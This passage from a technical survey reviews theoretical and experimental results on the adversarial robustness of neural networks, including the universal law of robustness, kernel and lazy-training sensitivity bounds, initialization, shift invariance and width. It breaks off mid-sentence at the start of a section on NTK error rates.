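Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any model with $p$ parameters. Inputs have $d$ coordinates and a length of about 1, and labels lie between −1 and 1. The law has three conditions:

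- The model's output depends on its parameters in a Lipschitz way, and the parameters are at most polynomially large in $n$ and $d$.
- The input distribution satisfies isoperimetry or is a mixture of distributions that do.
- The labels are noisy, with an average variance $\sigma^2>0$ once the input is known.

With high probability, every function in the model class with a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2-\xi$ then satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

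$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\xi}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Isoperimetry means that a function $f$ with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ is nearly constant on most inputs. Precisely, the probability that $f(x)$ differs from its mean by $t$ or more is at most $2\exp(-dt^2/(2cL^2))$ for some constant $c$. Gaussian inputs and inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere have this property.

The proof is easiest to follow with random ±1 labels. A function that stays close to its mean cannot take both values +1 and −1 often, so it takes at least one of them with probability at most about $\exp(-d/L^2)$. About half of the $n$ labels have that value, so the function fits them all with probability at most about $\exp(-nd/L^2)$. A model with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is at most about $\exp(p-nd/L^2)$,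 which is negligible unless $L^2$ is at least of order $nd/p$.

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, $n$ is 50,000 and $d$ is 3,072, so $nd$ is about 154 million. A model needs about that many parameters for a slope of order one. With 1.54 million parameters, a hundredth as many, the slope must be about 10 times larger. Merely fitting the labels takes on the order of 50,000 parameters.

The factor $\xi/\sigma$ weakens the law on clean data. If 1% of ±1 labels are flipped at random, $\sigma$ is about 0.2. A perfect fit has $\xi=\sigma^2$, so the factor is also about 0.2 and the required slope falls from 10 to 2. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that the law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

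They compare the law with earlier experiments on MNIST, in which the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10 to 90 percent at around 200,000 parameters and kept rising slowly up to 3 million. They assume the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, and predict that robust networks need 1 to 10 million parameters. They rightly call this comparison highly speculative, since the dimension is a guess and the jump occurred below the predicted range.

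### Weaker conditions and explicit constants

Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a version with every constant written out:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\xi}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{cQ}},$$

where $Q$ is at least $3.9\,p$. With CIFAR-10's $n$ and $d$, purely random labels and $c=1$, this bound reaches 1 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters, which could not fit 50,000 random labels anyway. Peter did not optimize the constants, so the true threshold may be far higher. But the figure of 154 million describes how the requirement scales, and nobody has proved it as a threshold for CIFAR-10.

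Peter also extends the law to inputs with heavier tails, mixtures whose components have different isoperimetry constants, models with several outputs, and data from a Markov chain. The rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$ mostly still holds, but requires extra conditions on the sample size.

Without isoperimetry, the bound is much weaker. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), Wu, Huang and Zhang prove a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for any bounded inputs, which does not have the factor of $d$. They also prove a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that does not depend on the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004.

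Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the limit on weight size for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Earlier proofs cover the weight space with a finite grid, which is impossible if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo instead works with the function itself. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink along a hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A function with slope at most $L$ can change its slope by at most $2L$ across a kink, which limits every kink's strength however large the original weights are. This gives the conjectured $\sqrt{n/m}$ bound, up to one logarithmic factor, for Gaussian inputs or inputs spread evenly over a sphere. The conjecture remains open for general activations. The limit on weights is necessary for three-layer networks, because Bubeck and Sellke constructed such networks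 with huge weights that violate the law.

A bound on slope is awkward for classifiers because rescaling the output changes the slope. In *The Price of Robustness* (2026), von Berg and colleagues instead use the expected distance to the decision boundary. According to Peter's summary of their result, if a classifier fits $n$ examples and comes from a finite class of $e^p$ functions, with $p\ge n$, this expected distance is of order at most $p/(n\sqrt d)$.

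None of these laws assumes a particular training method, so they also apply to networks that learn features.

### Why enough parameters are not sufficient

A large model may be able to represent a smooth fit that training never finds. Bubeck and Sellke construct one by placing a smooth bump of radius 1 around each training input, with the label as its height. Random inputs of unit length in high dimension are typically about 1.4 apart, so the bumps barely interfere, and the function fits every label with a slope of order one. Storing the data takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, which matches their law of robustness. But the function outputs zero at almost every new input, so it is useless for prediction.

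The example also shows that the law bounds only the steepest slope. The bump function is flat at almost every new input, so its average squared gradient is close to zero. Bubeck and Sellke note that one can in general fit the data with a function whose average squared gradient is exponentially small. To learn how sensitive a model is at typical test inputs, one therefore has to study the solution a specific training method produces.

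### Memorizing noise with a kernel

Dohmatob studied this question for kernel predictors, including random features and the NTK, with inputs distributed uniformly over the unit sphere and noisy labels. A model memorizes if its training error falls well below the best achievable test error. Dohmatob's measure, the square root of gradient energy, here includes only the part of the gradient tangent to the sphere.

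Linear regression shows why memorizing labels makes a model more sensitive to its inputs. With fewer examples than dimensions, random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the smallest weight vector that fits the labels is roughly $\sum_i y_ix_i$. For $n$ examples with labels of ±1, its length is about $\sqrt n$. This length is the model's slope, and it grows with the dataset because each training example adds its own direction to the gradient.

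For infinitely wide networks with $n<d$, Dohmatob proves a lower bound on sensitivity of order $\sqrt n$ times the gap between the best test error and the training error, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for every weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, including ridge regression. For ReLU random features, the smallest-norm interpolator attains this rate. The law of robustness gives only a trivial bound here, since $\sqrt{nd/p}$ goes to zero as the number of parameters $p$ goes to infinity.

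At finite width, with $m$ proportional to $d$, Dohmatob's lower bounds are $\sqrt n$ for random features and $\sqrt{n/m}$ for the NTK. These match the rates in the law of robustness, with $p=m$ and $p=md$ respectively, but they apply to the average slope instead of the steepest one. The finite-width NTK bound falls as the network widens, but the infinite-width bound does not. Both can hold because they are lower bounds, but for ReLU the finite-width one must become loose at large widths.

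The infinite-width result requires the kernel, as a function of $t=x\cdot x'$ for unit-length inputs $x$ and $x'$, to have a nonzero slope at $t=0$. This means the kernel must contain a linear part, as the ReLU kernel does. Dohmatob mentions the absolute value $|z|$ as an activation that fails this condition.

### Random features and the neural tangent model

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, ask when having enough parameters is sufficient for robustness. They measure sensitivity at a new input $z$ by $\|z\|\,\|\nabla f(z)\|$. To first order, an attacker who changes the input by 1 percent of its length can change the output by up to 1 percent of the sensitivity. They count a model as robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows while the labels stay of order one.

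Their analysis starts from the same gradient as the kernel attack, written in matrix form for a fully trained predictor:

$$\nabla f(z)=\bigl[\nabla_z\Theta(z,x_1),\ \dots,\ \nabla_z\Theta(z,x_n)\bigr]\;\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,y.$$

The inverse Gram matrix is the kernel part and depends only on the training data. The matrix in front of it describes how the test input interacts with each training example. In the proof for random features, Bombari and colleagues first subtract each feature's average, which would otherwise dominate both parts. If the labels contain independent noise, the noise alone contributes a gradient whose size is about the noise's standard deviation times the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the product of the two matrices.

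For $m$ random features with activation $\phi$, they show that the interaction matrix has a Frobenius norm of about

$$\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi'(g)]\bigr)^2\,m\sqrt{n/d},$$

where $g$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The average slope $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(g)]$ measures the linear part of the activation. It is about 0.61 for tanh and zero for any even function, such as $z^2$, because the slopes at $g$ and $-g$ cancel.

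When the activation's average slope is nonzero, the sensitivity of random features is at least of order $n^{1/6}$, however many features there are. The theorem requires a smooth activation, many more features than examples or input dimensions, and $n$ well below $d^{3/2}$. The growth is slow, since $n^{1/6}$ is about 6 for 50,000 examples and doubling it takes 64 times as much data. However, the sixth root is a worst case, and for $n$ between $d$ and $d^{3/2}$, multiplying the separate estimates gives a lower bound of order $d/\sqrt n$. This agrees with Dohmatob's $\sqrt n$ when $n=d$.

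The NTK model can do much better. Bombari and colleagues take a two-layer network with an even activation and pair its neurons to cancel the initial output, as Chizat and colleagues do. If the width is at least of order $n$ and at most of order $d$, the sensitivity at a new input is at most of order

$$\log m\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this is the rate in the law of robustness. The theorem also supports a second conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, that some two-layer networks attain this rate. However, their conjecture concerns a network's steepest slope, while the theorem only covers the slope at typical test inputs.

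An example with 1,000 random unit-length training inputs $x_i$ in $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions, and random labels $y_i$ of ±1, shows why an even activation helps. A new input $z$ has an inner product $t_i$ of about $\pm1/\sqrt d$ with each training input. The ReLU kernel has slope 1/4 at $t=0$, so each training example contributes a nearly fixed multiple of $y_ix_i$ to the gradient, as in linear regression. For the quadratic activation, the infinite-width kernel is $4t^2$. Its slope is proportional to $t$, so each contribution shrinks by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

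| | ReLU | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 15 | 1.1 |
| Size of the output | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Output divided by gradient length | 0.018 | 0.016 |

The quadratic network is more than 10 times as robust by Bombari and colleagues' measure. But its output is also about 15 times smaller, so the first-order distance to the decision boundary is about the same.

For evenly spread inputs and any labels of ±1, not only random ones, the quadratic predictor's output varies from one new input to another by at most about $\sqrt{2n}/d$, which is 0.015 here. The predictor fits the training labels but is almost constant everywhere else. An even activation also gives $z$ and $-z$ the same output, so the model cannot learn a linear function. The theorem guarantees bounded sensitivity only when $n$ is somewhat smaller than $m$, and $m$ can be at most proportional to $d$. It therefore requires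 fewer examples than input dimensions, up to a constant, whereas CIFAR-10 has 16 examples per dimension. In the range the theorem covers, an even kernel trained on evenly spread inputs learns almost nothing about new inputs.

Bombari and colleagues compared tanh with $z^2$ experimentally on Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used 400 to 1,600 training examples and increased the number of parameters. On the Gaussian data, sensitivity levelled off for tanh, both with random features and with the NTK, but kept falling for $z^2$. The plateau for the NTK with tanh was about 10 times as high as the values for $z^2$. The difference also appeared on the images, which do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data. Bombari and colleagues conjecture that the symmetry of the activation may be essential for robustness and not only a convenience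 in the proof.

### From random networks to lazily trained ones

Several theorists had already studied adversarial attacks on untrained networks. According to Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved that a few gradient steps find adversarial examples for random ReLU networks whose layers narrow sharply with depth. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) showed that one step is enough for wide, random two-layer networks, and Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended this result to networks with more layers.

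A random linear function shows the reason. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where $w$ has $d$ independent standard Gaussian entries and $x$ has length 1. The output is typically of order one, but the gradient is $w$, which has length about $\sqrt d$, so moving $x$ by a few multiples of $1/\sqrt d$ against the gradient is enough to change the output's sign.

Wang and colleagues prove that lazy training does not repair this weakness. They study the same two-layer ReLU network as Du and colleagues, with standard Gaussian starting weights. They call a trained network lazy if every neuron's weight vector has moved by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$. For any given input of unit length, with high probability over the initialization, one step along the input gradient changes the predicted class of every lazy network at once. The step has a length of order $1/\sqrt d$, and the width must satisfy

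$$\max\bigl\{d^{2.4},\ C_3\log(1/\gamma)\bigr\}\ \le\ m\ \le\ C_4\exp(d^{0.24}),$$

where $\gamma$ is the allowed probability of failure. It follows that lazy networks misclassify at least 90 percent of inputs under attack, for any distribution on the unit sphere.

The proof has three parts:

- The output is at most a constant, because the initial output is of order one and lazy training can add at most $C_0$.
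- The gradient has length at least $\sqrt d/4$. It starts with a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$, and training can change it by only about $C_0$ plus the effect of neurons that switch on or off. Since only about $\sqrt m$ neurons can switch, that effect is small compared with $\sqrt d$.
- The gradient barely changes over a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$, so the step reduces the output about as much as the linear approximation predicts.

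The unknown constants matter a great deal here. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, $d^{2.4}$ is about 8.8 million, but $\exp(d^{0.24})$ is only about 141. If $C_4$ were 1, no width could satisfy both requirements in dimensions below about 3 million. The estimates in the proof are also far from tight. With $C_0=10$ and $\gamma=0.1$, they guarantee a successful attack only when the perturbation is nearly twice as long as the input.

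Experiments give much smaller perturbations. Wang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, shrinking the images to vary $d$ from 25 to 784. They stopped training if any neuron left the lazy region, and every network had a test error below 1 percent. The gradient grew roughly like $\sqrt d$, and the smallest step that fooled the network shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the input. Letting the neurons move further during training made the networks harder to fool.

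They also trained networks adversarially with PGD, pulling the weights back into the lazy region after each step. With 1,000 neurons and $C_0=10$, robust accuracy dropped sharply to zero once the attack budget exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$, or 0.18 at full resolution. With the budget fixed at 0.2, robust accuracy fell quickly to zero as the radius of the lazy region dropped below about $25/\sqrt m$, but just above that radius the networks withstood the attack completely.

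Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But a movement of $25/\sqrt m$ still shrinks with width at the rate kernel theory allows. With 1,000 neurons it is 0.8, about 3 percent of the initial length of a neuron's weight vector. A simpler explanation for the 25 is that training has to cancel the initial gradient, whose length is about 20 when $d=784$. A movement of $C_0/\sqrt m$ changes the gradient by roughly $C_0$, so cancelling it should require a $C_0$ of about 20, close to the observed 25.

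### Robust and vulnerable lazy networks

Bombari and colleagues prove that a network in the kernel regime can be robust, while Wang and colleagues prove that every lazy network is vulnerable. Their assumptions differ in several ways:

| | Bombari and colleagues (NTK model) | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Even, with a Lipschitz derivative | ReLU |
| Width | At most of order $d$ | At least $d^{2.4}$ |
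| Input length | $\sqrt d$ | 1 |
| Variance of initial weights | $1/d$ | 1 |
| Initial output | Zero | Random, of order one |
| Criterion for robustness | Bounded change in output | Unchanged predicted class |

The scaling of inputs and weights matters little, because both results measure perturbations relative to the input and have a signal of order one reaching each neuron. The theorems cover ranges of width that do not overlap in high dimension, so they cannot contradict each other.

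The initial output explains most of the difference. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the gradient of order $\sqrt d$ comes entirely from the network's random initial output. Without it, their estimates bound the gradient by order $C_0$, which does not grow with dimension if $C_0$ is fixed. Their theorem therefore concerns sensitivity inherited from initialization and does not apply to a network whose initial output cancels. Bombari and colleagues set the initial output to zero for this reason.

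The activation matters when the network has to fit noise. For the 1,000 random labels above, the ReLU network's weights must move so far that $C_0$ is at least 46. The resulting gradient of length 15 comes from the linear part of the kernel, which an even activation removes. Dohmatob's infinite-width bound requires this linear part, so it does not conflict with the result of Bombari and colleagues.

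The two criteria can disagree about a single network. The quadratic network in the example has a bounded gradient, but a perturbation of about 2 percent of the input's length can change its predicted class. If inputs satisfy isoperimetry with $c=1$ in 3,072 dimensions, and any classifier, kernel or not, assigns half of them to each class, then at least 95 percent of inputs lie within 0.08 of an input assigned to the other class, however the classifier was trained. The theorem of Wang and colleagues is therefore informative mainly for well-separated classes, such as the digits 0 and 1, where their adversarially trained networks show that a robust classifier exists.

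## Comparisons of width, depth, initialization and convolution

Much of a lazily trained network's sensitivity comes from its random initial output and its activation function, both of which a designer can choose. Theorists have also compared the sensitivity of networks that differ in width, depth, initial weight scale and use of convolution. As with gradient energy, these comparisons are fair only between networks whose outputs are about equally large.

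### Random perturbations instead of attacks

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied fully connected ReLU networks using a measure they call perturbation stability. For a network with one output it is

$$\mathcal{P}(f,\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\nabla f(x)\cdot(\hat x-x)\bigr|,$$

where $\hat x$ is a random point in the Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $x$. The average runs over inputs, perturbations and, for lazy training, the random starting weights. Despite the name, a larger value means a less robust network.

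To first order, an attacker who moves a distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient changes the output by $\epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|$, the most that any perturbation of that length can. A random perturbation of the same length changes it by about $0.8\,\epsilon\|\nabla f(x)\|/\sqrt d$ on average, because in high dimension it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The worst case is therefore about 35 times as large as the average for the 784 pixels of MNIST and 69 times as large for CIFAR-10.

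For networks with one output and the same input size, this factor is a constant, so the average measure ranks them in the same order as their mean gradient length. With ten outputs, the ranking can change because the effect of a random perturbation depends on all the output gradients, while an attacker can target the most sensitive combination of outputs. Two networks with the same average can then differ in worst-case sensitivity by a factor of up to about 3.9. Like gradient energy, the average measure ignores the distance to the decision boundary.

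### How a perturbation passes through the layers

Zhu and colleagues compare three common initializations, which all draw the weights from Gaussians with mean zero and differ only in the variances. The network has $L$ weight matrices, hidden layers of width $m$, $d$ inputs, $o$ outputs and no biases. The last three columns of the table give typical values for an untrained network with one output and a 784-dimensional input of unit length.

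| Initialization | Variance of input, hidden and output weights | Gradient length, $L=2$ | Gradient length, $L=10$ | Output, $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | $1/d,\ 1/m,\ 1/m$ | 0.71 | 0.044 | 0.0016 |
| He | $2/d,\ 2/m,\ 2/m$ | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.051 |
| NTK | $2/m,\ 2/m,\ 1/o$ | 28 | 28 | 1 |

"NTK initialization" is only a name for these variances, since one can compute a tangent kernel for any of the three.

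The effect of depth comes from the hidden layers. If the hidden weights have variance $\beta^2$, a perturbation of length $s$ produces $m$ new entries, each with variance $\beta^2s^2$. On average, ReLU blocks half of them. Each layer therefore multiplies the expected squared length by

$$\gamma^2=\frac{m\beta^2}{2}.$$

This factor is 1 under the He and NTK initializations and 1/2 under LeCun. A network with ten weight matrices has eight between hidden layers, so LeCun initialization shrinks a perturbation to 1/16 of its length across those eight.

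The output shrinks as much as the gradient because the image passes through the same layers. In every row of the table, the output divided by the gradient length is 0.036, or $1/\sqrt{784}$. A LeCun network is a He network with every weight divided by $\sqrt2$, which divides all outputs by $2^{L/2}$ and changes no predicted class, with or without an attack. The NTK initialization is also a rescaling of the other two, so before training all three are equally robust as classifiers.

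### The bound for lazily trained networks

Zhu and colleagues' main theorem is an upper bound that is meant to hold after lazy training. Up to a constant, it is

$$\frac{\mathcal P(f,\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\ \lesssim\ \Bigl(\sqrt{L^3m^2\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{m\,o\,\beta_1^2\beta_L^2}\Bigr)\gamma^{L-2},$$

where $\beta_1^2$ and $\beta_L^2$ are the variances of the input and output weights. The second term is the sensitivity of the untrained network, and the first is supposed to cover what training changes.

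For He initialization, the bracket becomes $\sqrt{L^3m/d}\;e^{-m/L^3}+\sqrt{o/d}$. As width grows, the bracket first rises because of the square root, then falls because of the exponential, and approaches the constant $\sqrt{o/d}$. Zhu and colleagues conclude that width harms robustness in under-parameterized networks and improves it in over-parameterized ones. They also conclude that depth harms robustness under He and NTK initialization, because of the factor $L^3$, and improves it exponentially under LeCun initialization, because $\gamma^{L-2}$ halves with every two layers.

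These conclusions are stronger than the bound supports. An upper bound can rise while the sensitivity falls. The formula also doesn't include the number of training examples, so the bound's turning point cannot mark the change from under- to over-parameterization. Taken literally, the first term peaks at a width of $L^3/2$, which is 4 neurons for $L=2$ and 500 for $L=10$. The $L^3$ factor disappears along with the exponential term, so the bound does not depend on depth for very wide He networks.

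There is also an error in the proof. It claims that training changes the input gradient by an amount that vanishes exponentially as the network widens. For a ReLU network without biases, $f(x)=\nabla f(x)\cdot x$, so at an input of unit length the gradient must change by at least as much as the output does. If the claim were true, training would leave the predictions of a very wide network unchanged. The mistake is in an average over possible gradient changes $\delta$, where the proof uses a probability estimate for all $\delta>0$. For He initialization that estimate is valid only when $\delta$ is at least about $\sqrt{2m/d}$, since below this value it would require the squared movement of the weights to be negative. Without the invalid range, the argument gives a bound that grows like $\sqrt m$, as earlier bounds do. (This follows from a direct calculation, not a published correction.)

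The same identity contradicts the claim that depth helps under LeCun initialization. Any network of this kind that outputs ±1 on unit-length inputs has a gradient of length at least 1 at those inputs, so its perturbation stability is at least about $0.8\,\epsilon/\sqrt d$ at any depth. The LeCun bound falls below this value once the network is deep enough, and at those depths it can hold only for networks that have not fitted their labels.

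### Experiments on width and depth

Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST at depths $L$ of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and eleven widths from 16 to 16,384. They used stochastic gradient descent with cross-entropy loss for 50 epochs, a batch size of 64 and an initial learning rate of 0.001. At all five depths, perturbation stability rose with width and then fell. Perturbation stability increased with depth under He initialization and decreased with depth under LeCun initialization. Convolutional networks showed larger differences between depths, and ResNets had only a slight turning point in width.

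The measured trends agree with the bound, but differences in output size could explain the depth results even if the networks were equally robust. A LeCun network has smaller weights than a He network, so its tangent kernel is smaller by a factor of $2^{L-1}$, or 512 at $L=10$. With the same learning rate and number of epochs, a deep LeCun network therefore probably ends with much smaller outputs, and so with smaller gradients. Zhu and colleagues warn that such networks are hard to train. Dividing each network's perturbation stability by its typical gap between class scores, or measuring accuracy under attack, would help separate the two explanations, but they report neither.

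For training outside the lazy regime, they prove a bound for two-layer networks whose starting weights have standard deviation $m^{-c}$, with $c\ge1.5$. The width must be much larger than $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and the bound covers only an early stage of training:

$$\frac{\mathcal P(f_t,\epsilon)}{\epsilon}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\sqrt{n\log m}+n}{m^{c-1}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n^3m}}+\frac{1}{m^{c-0.5}}\right).$$

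The right-hand side falls as the network widens. For $c=2$ the stated rate is $m^{-2.5}$, but that rate comes from the smaller of the two terms in brackets. The larger term gives $m^{-1.5}$ for fixed $n$, ignoring logarithms.

The proof bounds the gradient by $\sum_r|a_r|\,\|w_r\|$, the sum over neurons of the output weight's size times the length of the input weight vector. The same sum bounds the network's output at every unit-length input. With 100 examples, a million neurons and $c=2$, the sum is about $10^{-10}$ before constants. The network therefore still outputs almost exactly zero everywhere at the stage the theorem covers, and the theorem shows that a network is insensitive to changes in its input before it has learned anything.

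In the matching experiment, two-layer networks with starting weights of standard deviation $1/m^2$ had much lower perturbation stability than He networks after 50 epochs, and their stability kept falling as width increased. To show that such small weights can still produce a useful model, Zhu and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with each initialization. Test accuracy was 92.14 percent with the small weights and 92.89 percent with He initialization. They call the He version lazy, but it is very unlikely to be in the kernel regime, because a ResNet that Chizat and colleagues forced to train lazily on the same data reached only 56.7 percent. The experiment therefore compares two scales of starting weights more than it compares lazy training with feature learning.

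### Two images that differ in the sign of one pixel

Convolution changes the form of the predictor as well as its scale. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of an image. If the filter wraps around at the edges and the network then averages over all positions, shifting the image does not change the output. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) studied how this invariance affects the distance between an image and the decision boundary.

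One example has two training images, each with $d$ pixels and a grey background of zeros. Image $x$ has a single white pixel with value 1, and image $-x$ has a single black pixel with value −1 in the same place. The distance between the images is 2, so the best linear classifier puts its boundary at a distance of 1 from each, and an attacker has to erase the white or black pixel to cross it.

Now require the classifier to give the same label to every shifted copy of an image. Take a linear classifier with unit weight vector $w$. Averaging $w\cdot x$ over all $d$ shifts of $x$ gives

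$$\frac1d\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_i x_i\Bigr),$$

so on average only the total brightness of the image matters. All the shifts of a class must lie on the correct side of the boundary, so the gap between the classes cannot exceed the gap between their averages. That gap is largest when all the weights are equal, $w_i=1/\sqrt d$. The white-dot image then has the value $1/\sqrt d$ and the black-dot image $-1/\sqrt d$, and each lies at a distance of only $1/\sqrt d$ from the boundary.

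For 3,072 pixels, the distance to the boundary is about 0.018. An attacker can reach it by darkening every pixel by 1/3,072, which leaves the white dot plainly visible. For the fully connected classifier, the distance is 55 times as large.

### From linear classifiers to tangent kernels

Neural networks need not be linear, but for this pair of images the kernel predictors are. With both layers trained, the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network is

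$$k(z,x)=\frac1\pi\bigl(2\,z\cdot x\,(\pi-\phi)+\|z\|\,\|x\|\sin\phi\bigr),$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between $z$ and $x$. The angle between $z$ and $-x$ is $\pi-\phi$. By symmetry the two training images get opposite weights, so the predictor is proportional to $k(z,x)-k(z,-x)$. The sine terms cancel and leave $2\,z\cdot x$. After scaling to fit the labels, the predictor is $z\cdot x/\|x\|^2$, which is the value of the dot's pixel.

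The convolutional tangent kernel with average pooling compares every patch of one image with every patch of the other, using the same function $k$, and averages the results. The nonlinear parts again cancel for each pair of patches. The remainder is proportional to the total brightness of $z$ times the total brightness of $x$, so the predictor adds up the pixels of $z$. Both kernel predictors output exactly ±1 on the training images, which makes their gradients comparable. The gradient has length 1 for the fully connected predictor and $\sqrt d$, about 55, for the convolutional predictor. In this case a random-perturbation measure would rank the two correctly.

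Singla and colleagues also trained finite networks on the two images and then attacked the networks. Fooling the fully connected network required a perturbation of length close to 1, while the length required for the convolutional network fell approximately as $1/\sqrt d$.

Shift invariance alone does not force the boundary this close. The function that adds an image's brightest and darkest pixel values is also shift-invariant and classifies both dots correctly. The smallest perturbation that reaches its boundary has length 0.71 regardless of dimension. One such perturbation dims the white dot to 0.5 and darkens another pixel to −0.5. No shift-invariant classifier can do better for both images, because a shifted black dot is only $\sqrt2$ away from the white one. Invariance therefore accounts for the drop in distance from 1 to 0.71, and the much larger drop, from 0.71 to 0.018, comes from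 the simple function that kernel regression selects.

### Shift invariance on real and synthetic data

Singla and colleagues measured shift invariance on ordinary datasets by consistency, the percentage of predictions that stay the same when the image shifts at random. In one test on MNIST, they used one convolutional layer with 1,000 filters as large as the image and varied only the circular padding. Without padding, this is a fully connected network with 1,000 hidden units, and its consistency was 18 percent. With 28 pixels of padding, consistency reached 98 percent. Robust accuracy under PGD fell as consistency rose.

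Comparisons between standard architectures point the same way but have more possible explanations:

- On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, fully connected networks had clean accuracy similar to that of shift-invariant ones and were more robust, especially at large budgets.
- On the house-number images of SVHN, ResNets had higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under strong attack.
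- On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the older network AlexNet had a consistency of 78 percent, compared with more than 85 percent for the other convolutional networks, and was the most robust of them.
- Two vision transformers, with consistencies of 78 and 84 percent, withstood attacks better than two ResNets with 87 and 88 percent.

These architectures also differ in depth, pooling and training. The attack used only ten PGD steps, so some of the measured robustness could come from the attack failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

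Experiments on synthetic data show that invariance can also improve robustness. Singla and colleagues built two-class problems in 2,000 dimensions with $n$ mutually orthogonal training vectors per class. In one problem the vectors were random, and in the other they were sine and cosine waves, with odd frequencies in one class and even in the other. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to change the prediction.

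| Training vectors and network | $n=50$ | $n=100$ | $n=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, fully connected | 0.113 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Random vectors, convolutional | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| Waves, fully connected | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.103 |
| Waves, convolutional | 0.272 | 0.251 | 0.326 |

A shifted wave is a linear combination of the sine and cosine already in the training set, so shift invariance adds no new directions for the classifier to separate. But the shifts of a random vector span the whole space.

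The fully connected results for random vectors are close to those of linear regression. Linear regression has a slope of $\sqrt{2n}$, which puts the boundary at a distance of $1/\sqrt{2n}$, or 0.100, 0.071 and 0.050 for $n=50$, 100 and 200. Singla and colleagues also added a component shared by all vectors of a class, which widened the gap between the classes without reducing the dimension. The distance for $n=200$ rose from 0.060 to 0.170, nearly the 0.181 they measured for $n=50$, so the gap between the classes predicted robustness better than dimension did.

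### Disagreement about width

Empirical studies of ordinary training mostly find that larger networks are more robust. In *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, Borji (2022) trained 26 small convolutional networks with roughly $10^4$ to $10^6$ parameters on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, five times each, and attacked them with FGSM and 20-step PGD. Performance rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off, although some larger networks were less robust than smaller ones.

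Borji's main plots show the average of clean and robust accuracy, so a network that improves only on clean images scores higher. When he divided by clean accuracy to correct for this, the trend persisted but was weaker. The networks also differ in filter size, pooling and dilation, so comparing them by parameter count does not isolate the effect of width.

Weak attacks could also create a false trend if they fail more often on large networks. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation. They scaled each architecture to ten sizes, attacked the networks with PGD and AutoAttack, and ran a diagnostic tool that detects known ways gradient attacks fail. They found no such failures, and over-parameterized networks were still more robust than under-parameterized ones.

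*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses kernel theory to argue the opposite. It proves that near initialization the local slope of the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{mL}$ and concludes that wider networks are more vulnerable, which it supports with experiments on adversarially trained networks. But $\sqrt{mL}$ is again only an upper bound. Under the NTK initialization above, the untrained gradient has length about $\sqrt d$ at every width.

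The two sides also measure different things. Wu and colleagues use "perturbation stability" for the share of inputs whose predictions stay the same under every allowed perturbation, whether or not they are correct, so for them a higher value is better. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs whose predictions are both stable and correct. A wider network can therefore have less stable predictions and still gain robust accuracy if it classifies enough additional inputs correctly.

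## Error rates for early-stopped and overfitted kernels

Statisticians judge robustness by how fast adversarial risk falls as the number of training examples $n$ grows, and whether any other method could make it fall faster. For the NTK, this rate depends on when training stops. A wide network stopped at the right time has a worst-case adversarial risk within a constant factor of the best that any method can guarantee, but if it trains until it fits noisy labels exactly, its adversarial risk can grow with more data.

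### The best possible rate

Suppose the inputs $X$ are spread over the unit cube in $d$ dimensions, with no region left nearly empty, and each label is $f^*(X)$ plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The dimension stays fixed as $n$ grows. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, compare the prediction at the attacked input with the noiseless target at the original input:

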